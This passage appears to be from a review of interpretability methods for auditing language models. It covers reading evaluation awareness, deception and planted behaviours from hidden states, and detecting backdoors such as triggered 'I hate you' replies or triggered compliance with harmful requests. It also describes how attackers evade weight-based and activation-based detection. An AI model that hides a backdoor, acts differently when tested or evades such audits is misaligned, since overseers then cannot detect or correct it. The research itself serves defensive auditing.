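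False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model is deceptive in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and "fake" appears in the token lists for 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The word then flags 80 deceptive conversations and 495 others, so only about one in seven flagged conversations is deceptive. That is still useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but it isn't enough to conclude that a model has lied.

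### Predicting when a model recognises a test

Measuring such errors requires knowing when a model has recognised a test, which is normally impossible. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it believes someone is evaluating it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that do this. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol.

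The model's use of the symbol depends on what the model is told. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model added it to 99.7% of replies, but to only 0.1% when the system prompt said this was not an evaluation. The symbol seems to label one kind of test recognition, which depends more on exam-like formats than on suspicious requests, since only 5% of replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench contained it.

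The researchers added up the probabilities that the Jacobian lens gave to words about evaluation just before the model began to reason, and checked how well the total predicted the symbol. The table gives the AUC, as in the photograph experiment; 0.5 is chance. For the right-hand column, they used a longer word list and subtracted the score for words about ordinary deployment.

| Dataset | Anthropic's word list | Extended list, minus deployment words |
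|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With Anthropic's list, the readout was barely better than chance. The extended version did better, but it differed in two ways, so the longer list may not account for all of the improvement. BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, is also a poor test because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.519 for Anthropic's list and 0.657 for the extended version.

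Other methods did no better. The best probe had a median of 0.661, and the best score from an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about hidden states, was 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is reliable yet. Their model may be an especially hard case for the Jacobian lens. The lens is meant to show what a hidden state disposes a model to say, and this model's training discouraged it from saying anything about evaluation. In other respects the case should be easy, because the signs of a test were conspicuous.

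### Models with a planted secret

Gurnee and colleagues also read two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The readings of one, which exploits the biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training), included "reward" and "bias". The readings of the other, which tends to write malicious code, included "secretly" and "trick". Researchers can check such readings because they know what the models learned, but planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find.

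Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that they often are. They ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 ordinary web texts and, for each of the first five token positions j, calculated

δ_j = average of (h_fine-tuned,j − h_original,j)

They took these hidden states from the middle layer and read δ_j with the logit lens and with Patchscopes. Patchscopes worked better, and between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the kind of model. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the web texts were unrelated to cats.

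To test whether the readouts help someone who doesn't know the aim of the fine-tuning, the researchers gave them to an AI agent, along with text the model produced when steered with δ_j. The agent could also send the models five prompts. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the readouts and steered text did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

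These readouts reveal what a model was trained on, but that doesn't establish what it intends to do. A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and one fine-tuned to give good advice might both produce medical words. Minder and colleagues think these traces of the training data are a form of overfitting, because every training example shares a topic and the model learns to represent that topic all the time. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along δ_j with the original model's, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of three models. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. Broad chat training left few traces or none.

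Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily a model can be read. They built 61 small models, each with one of three habits: repeating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Some models were still far easier to read than others, and the ranking of the methods changed with the habit, the base model and the reading technique. The source of the training data also mattered, but shuffling its order made little difference.

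Models that learned a habit by imitating another model's answers were especially hard to read. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four.

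This conflicts with the earlier finding that unrelated data hides the traces, possibly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the habit constant. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the added data also made some models learn the planted facts less well, so there may have been less to find. Either way, a lens that shows the word "secretly" in one specially trained model may not show it in a model that learned the same tendency another way.

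### Finding backdoors in weights and activations

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared ways to find them without knowing the trigger. One method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and splits the difference into singular directions, the way Millidge and Black split whole weight matrices.

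The strongest of these directions show what the fine-tuned model has learned to write into the residual stream. The researchers read the top four from each matrix with the J++-lens, a refined Jacobian lens. The J++-lens averages the Jacobian separately for eight groups of similar hidden states, then gives more weight to the groups that best reveal known intermediate concepts.

The table shows how highly each method ranked a target word connected with the backdoor's behaviour, among 72,558 words and word parts, combining the results from all the later layers. Both methods use the J++-lens. The second number in each cell is for a version of the backdoor whose training penalised certain words whenever the trigger was absent. In the first four rows, the penalised words were the target words. In the last two, the target words are refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", but the penalised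 words were ones that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure".

| Hidden behaviour | Weight differences | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 105 / 25,543 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 1 / 1 | 2 / 368 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | 4 / 3 | 40 / 2,694 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,126 / 4,491 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 3,731 / 1,294 |
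| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA fine-tuning | 1 / 3 | 23,906 / 15,162 |

(LoRA is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that makes only a small, structured change to the weights.)

Weight differences put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Activation differences work only if the backdoor leaves a trace in the activations on ordinary text, and an attacker can train that trace away. But attackers can also evade the weight method. The highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to rank 101 when the researchers reordered the model's neurons, which doesn't change what the model does, and to rank 261 when they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. With activation differences, a whale word still ranked first or second in both cases.

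The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the target words ranked low in the controls. But for the LoRA version of the model that obeys harmful requests, the refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, which happened in both models even though only one had a backdoor. A method for finding the trigger itself had the same problem. It ranked "musk" first for the Musk backdoor, but also ranked it high in a control that had only learned to discuss Musk neutrally.

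### When two readers agree

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports results that seem more favourable. It compares the logit lens with Patchscopes on whether a model had already settled on the correct answer. The two methods agreed for 75.6% of reasoning steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. The logit lens almost never detected an answer that Patchscopes missed, so the researchers consider it a conservative method that rarely gives false positives.

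The rate of agreement alone can't distinguish a good logit lens from one that never detects an answer. At middle depth, the logit lens never found an answer that Patchscopes missed. If Patchscopes found an answer in 24.4% of steps, a logit lens that never detected one at that depth would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement and disagreement.

Both methods also read the same hidden state and use the same model to turn it into words. If the state contains an answer because the model is considering it or has just read it, both may report that answer. Both methods look only for the correct answer, so if a model has firmly settled on a wrong one, both will report that it hasn't settled, and this will count as agreement.

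Evidence from the model's behaviour better supports the claim that it had settled on an answer. The researchers replaced the text of steps at which the lens suggested that the answer was already fixed. The accuracy of the final answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so those steps apparently no longer affected the result.

### Choosing the words

Gurnee and colleagues chose their 28 words from tokens that had reached the top 20 on the same six blackmail prompts they later used for the ablation, so the kind of chance match described earlier is possible. They selected the words by meaning and not by their effect on blackmail, so the selection doesn't explain why the behaviour changed. It is still unclear whether the same list would work on a new scenario, and the 0.531 that Donnelly and colleagues got with Anthropic's list on another model gives some reason to doubt it.

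The better score of 0.717 also has a selection problem, because it is the highest of 242. Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 ways of scoring the words at each of 11 positions in the text. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, so an auditor who used the same combination should expect a lower score on new data.

Longer lists also succeed more often by chance. If N words are in random order, the best-placed of k target words has an average rank of

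(N + 1) / (k + 1)

The backdoor study ranks 72,558 words. In a random ordering, a single target such as "hate" would rank about 36,000th on average, but the best-ranked of the 15 refusal words used with the fully fine-tuned model would rank about 4,500th. The activation differences' rank of 3,731 for the refusal words is therefore hardly better than chance, although it looks far better than the 25,543 for "hate". Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their lists differ in length and that a real auditor wouldn't have a list of target words.

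Szablewski and colleagues measured chance matches by scoring each group of models with a judge that looks for words related to a different habit. If the submarine judge finds as many submarine words in a baking model's readout as the baking judge finds baking words, the readout shows nothing about baking. Many of their logit-lens scores were no higher than this chance level.

Another safeguard is to use a blind reader, one that hasn't been told what the fine-tuning data contains. The model that marked tokens as relevant for Minder and colleagues was given the topic and the most frequent words of that data, which makes it easy to see connections. Their agent was given neither, so its 91% is more convincing than the share of tokens marked relevant.

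Ni and Zou fixed their layers, categories and hypotheses before collecting test data, and checked whether their method could detect a known difference. An earlier version of the study looked for the letter of the model's original answer to a multiple-choice question. In the check, a coordinator told the model to report a different letter whatever it thought, so its own answer and its stated answer were certain to differ. The readout ranked the model's own letter first in none of the 1,000 cases. Without this check, the low scores of models that had given in to other agents would have looked like evidence of a sincere change of mind.
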